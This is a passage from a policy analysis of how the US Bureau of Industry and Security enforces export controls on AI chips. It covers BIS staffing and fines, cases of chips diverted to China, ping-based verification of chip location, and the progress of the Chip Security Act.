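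Companies can also adjust to a new rule before BIS lists them. McGuire, citing the New York Times, notes that Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singapore company in November 2023, three weeks after BIS tightened its rules to block sales to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider four days later. The timing does not prove a plan to evade the rule, but suppliers should have been cautious because the company had no customers and very little money.

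Grunewald describes an even simpler warning sign in the New York case. A Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would need more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity. All of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts. A seller could have checked whether the firm had enough power by asking for its electricity contract.

Research on larger companies suggests that listings change how honest suppliers behave. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three co-authors, used supply-chain data to follow American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. Those suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers that the controls did not cover. Their share prices also fell, erasing a combined $130 billion in market value.

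The study supports the idea that a listing makes suppliers cautious about dealing with companies well beyond the one named. But it measured open business relationships between established companies, which smuggling fronts try to avoid.

The effect of a listing also depends on how freely BIS licenses sales to the listed company. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for sales to companies on the Entity List, most of them for sales to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. BIS granted only 16 new licenses in the last three quarters of 2025. A study that averaged the effects of listings over both periods would mix companies that could still buy a great deal with companies that could buy almost nothing.

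### How many people enforce the rules?

BIS has more money than it did, but its enforcement staff is still small. The agency has $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to Mondaq. Its enforcement unit's budget rose from $87 million in fiscal 2025 to $122 million in 2026, and the unit has 299 positions this fiscal year. The administration has asked Congress to increase the unit to 669 positions in 2027, including 290 more agents.

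BIS enforcement staff cover every controlled American product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. In its budget request for 2026, BIS (2025) said that each agent was handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads. Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that enforcement resources were "spread too thin". The caseload supports his claim, though an agency head who wants a larger budget has an incentive to make it.

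The shortage matters most abroad, where officials must check whether servers are where they should be. BIS had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025, according to Axios (2025). In fiscal 2025, the agency completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, and officers posted abroad did about 88 percent of them. With 12 officers, that comes to about 135 checks each, or more than one every two working days. An officer working at that pace probably could not routinely match thousands of serial numbers in a data center.

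By July 2026 BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas, and it wants 65. Kessler did not say in his testimony how many work in Southeast Asia. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* counted a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS may have added people there since, but the new posts Gerut mentioned in May were in Taiwan and Finland. The November 2026 rule will create more work in the region, because BIS has to judge license applications for four countries there and check that approved chips stay put.

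### Do the fines punish chip smuggling?

Gerut reported in May 2026 that BIS had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over the previous 12 months for illegal transfers of semiconductor technology to China. At least $347 million of that came from two companies that were not accused of diverting AI chips. Applied Materials paid $252 million over manufacturing equipment, and Cadence paid $95 million over chip design software. Gerut did not link any of the remaining roughly $73 million to an AI chip case. In an interview with Kharon, export controls lawyer Fisher-Owens discussed a series of BIS penalties from early 2026, nearly all of which involved sales to SMIC.

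The Applied Materials case was about ion implanters, machines that embed charged atoms in silicon to control how it conducts electricity. BIS put the customer on the Entity List in 2020, but in 2021 and 2022 Applied Materials sent about $126 million worth of the machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China without a license. BIS (2026) announced the settlement in February 2026 and said the penalty, twice the value of the goods, was the legal maximum.

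Applied Materials settled more than three years after the last shipment, long after the machines had reached the customer. But the company agreed to audits of its compliance program, and the employees and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work there. Other large manufacturers have good reason to avoid the same outcome.

A fine has much less effect on a smuggling network that expects to abandon its company. Peters (2026), who heads enforcement at BIS, told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that the maximum civil fine was too low to deter violators. Peters put it at about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, and compared it with up to about $1.2 million per violation of the arms export rules. The difference matters mainly for small sales, because the maximum for a $10 million chip order is already $20 million.

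He may still be right about deterrence. Suppose a smuggler buys chips for $10 million and resells them for $15 million to $20 million, for a gross profit of $5 million to $10 million. With a 25 percent chance of paying the maximum fine of $20 million, the expected penalty is $5 million, which at most cancels the smaller profit. The real chance of paying is probably lower. The 25 percent is Epoch AI's guess at the chance of detection, and a front company may have no money left when BIS finds it, so prison is a more serious threat to the people running it.

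Peters also said that his unit had brought in $192 million in criminal and civil penalties and more than $81 million in forfeitures in fiscal 2025, on a budget of $87 million. Those figures are a good argument for funding the unit but a poor measure of whether chip smuggling is falling. A single settlement over old shipments can double the annual total, and the convictions that BIS counts for that year include cases about guns for Mexico and aircraft parts for Venezuela.

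### Does enforcement come too late?

Critics say the government usually acts after the chips are gone. *5G CATS* argues that investigators in chip cases reconstructed the diversion from shipping and payment records months or years later. David Rybicki, a lawyer who handles export investigations, told Gerut that cases now under investigation probably will not lead to charges or civil penalties for several years. By then a data center may have used up most of its chips' useful life.

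The criticism is fair for the New York case but too broad for the others. In the Texas and Florida cases, agents stopped chips before they left the country. Even in the New York case, Epoch AI reports that BIS had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before the charges became public. Indictment dates therefore exaggerate the delay, because investigators can stop goods without announcing it.

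But the known seizures are small compared with the estimated trade. Hsu agreed to buy about 7,000 chips, including many that he never delivered. That is 1.5 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025, so the government would need dozens of similar successes for seizures alone to make a large difference.

Defenders of enforcement do not expect it to catch every shipment. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told a colleague that the aim is to disrupt large smuggling rings and so reduce future diversion. One arrest can also reveal years of earlier deals. In the Texas case, The Wire China used court papers and website records to trace the Hong Kong buyer, Fortune Global, to Shengda, a Shenzhen logistics company. Fortune Global's website and Shengda's English site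 went offline after the reporters asked for comment.

Exposure of this kind helps suppliers turn away a known buyer, but its effect on the total amount of smuggling depends on how quickly other buyers take over. Resale markups of 50 to 100 percent give them a strong incentive to do so. The reply to the critics is therefore convincing about individual networks, but it hasn't been shown to hold for the trade as a whole.

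### Checking where the chips are

The government could act sooner if it learned within days that a chip had moved. In ping-based location verification, trusted servers send a signal to the chip and time its reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen are about 2,500 kilometers apart, for example, so a signal would need at least 17 milliseconds for the round trip. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds cannot be in Shenzhen.

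A slow reply is harder to interpret because the network may be congested. A chip that does not reply could be in China, in storage or switched off. The method would therefore give investigators leads rather than proof, and it would not physically stop a shipment. It would make the trick alleged in the New York case much harder, though, because a dummy server with a real serial number cannot answer a signal.

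The CSET researchers assessed five kinds of verification: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation met all their standards for accuracy, security and reliability. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings, but the researchers still recommend inspections to follow up on suspicious results. Feldgoise said it is "unknowable" how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

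The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips. As drafted, it allowed physical inspections, ping signals or statements from the companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Statements would be the weakest option, because a company that has sold its chips to China can lie about where they are.

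The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but in December 2025 it announced software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could show which country the chips are in.

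A House committee passed the bill in March 2026, according to the references in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). In June, Huizenga offered a version as an amendment in *Chip Security* (2026). It would first order the government to assess possible methods, so a tracking requirement might not take effect for some time. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that by early December the House had included the act in its final version of the annual defense policy bill. Congress was on track to pass the defense bill within days.
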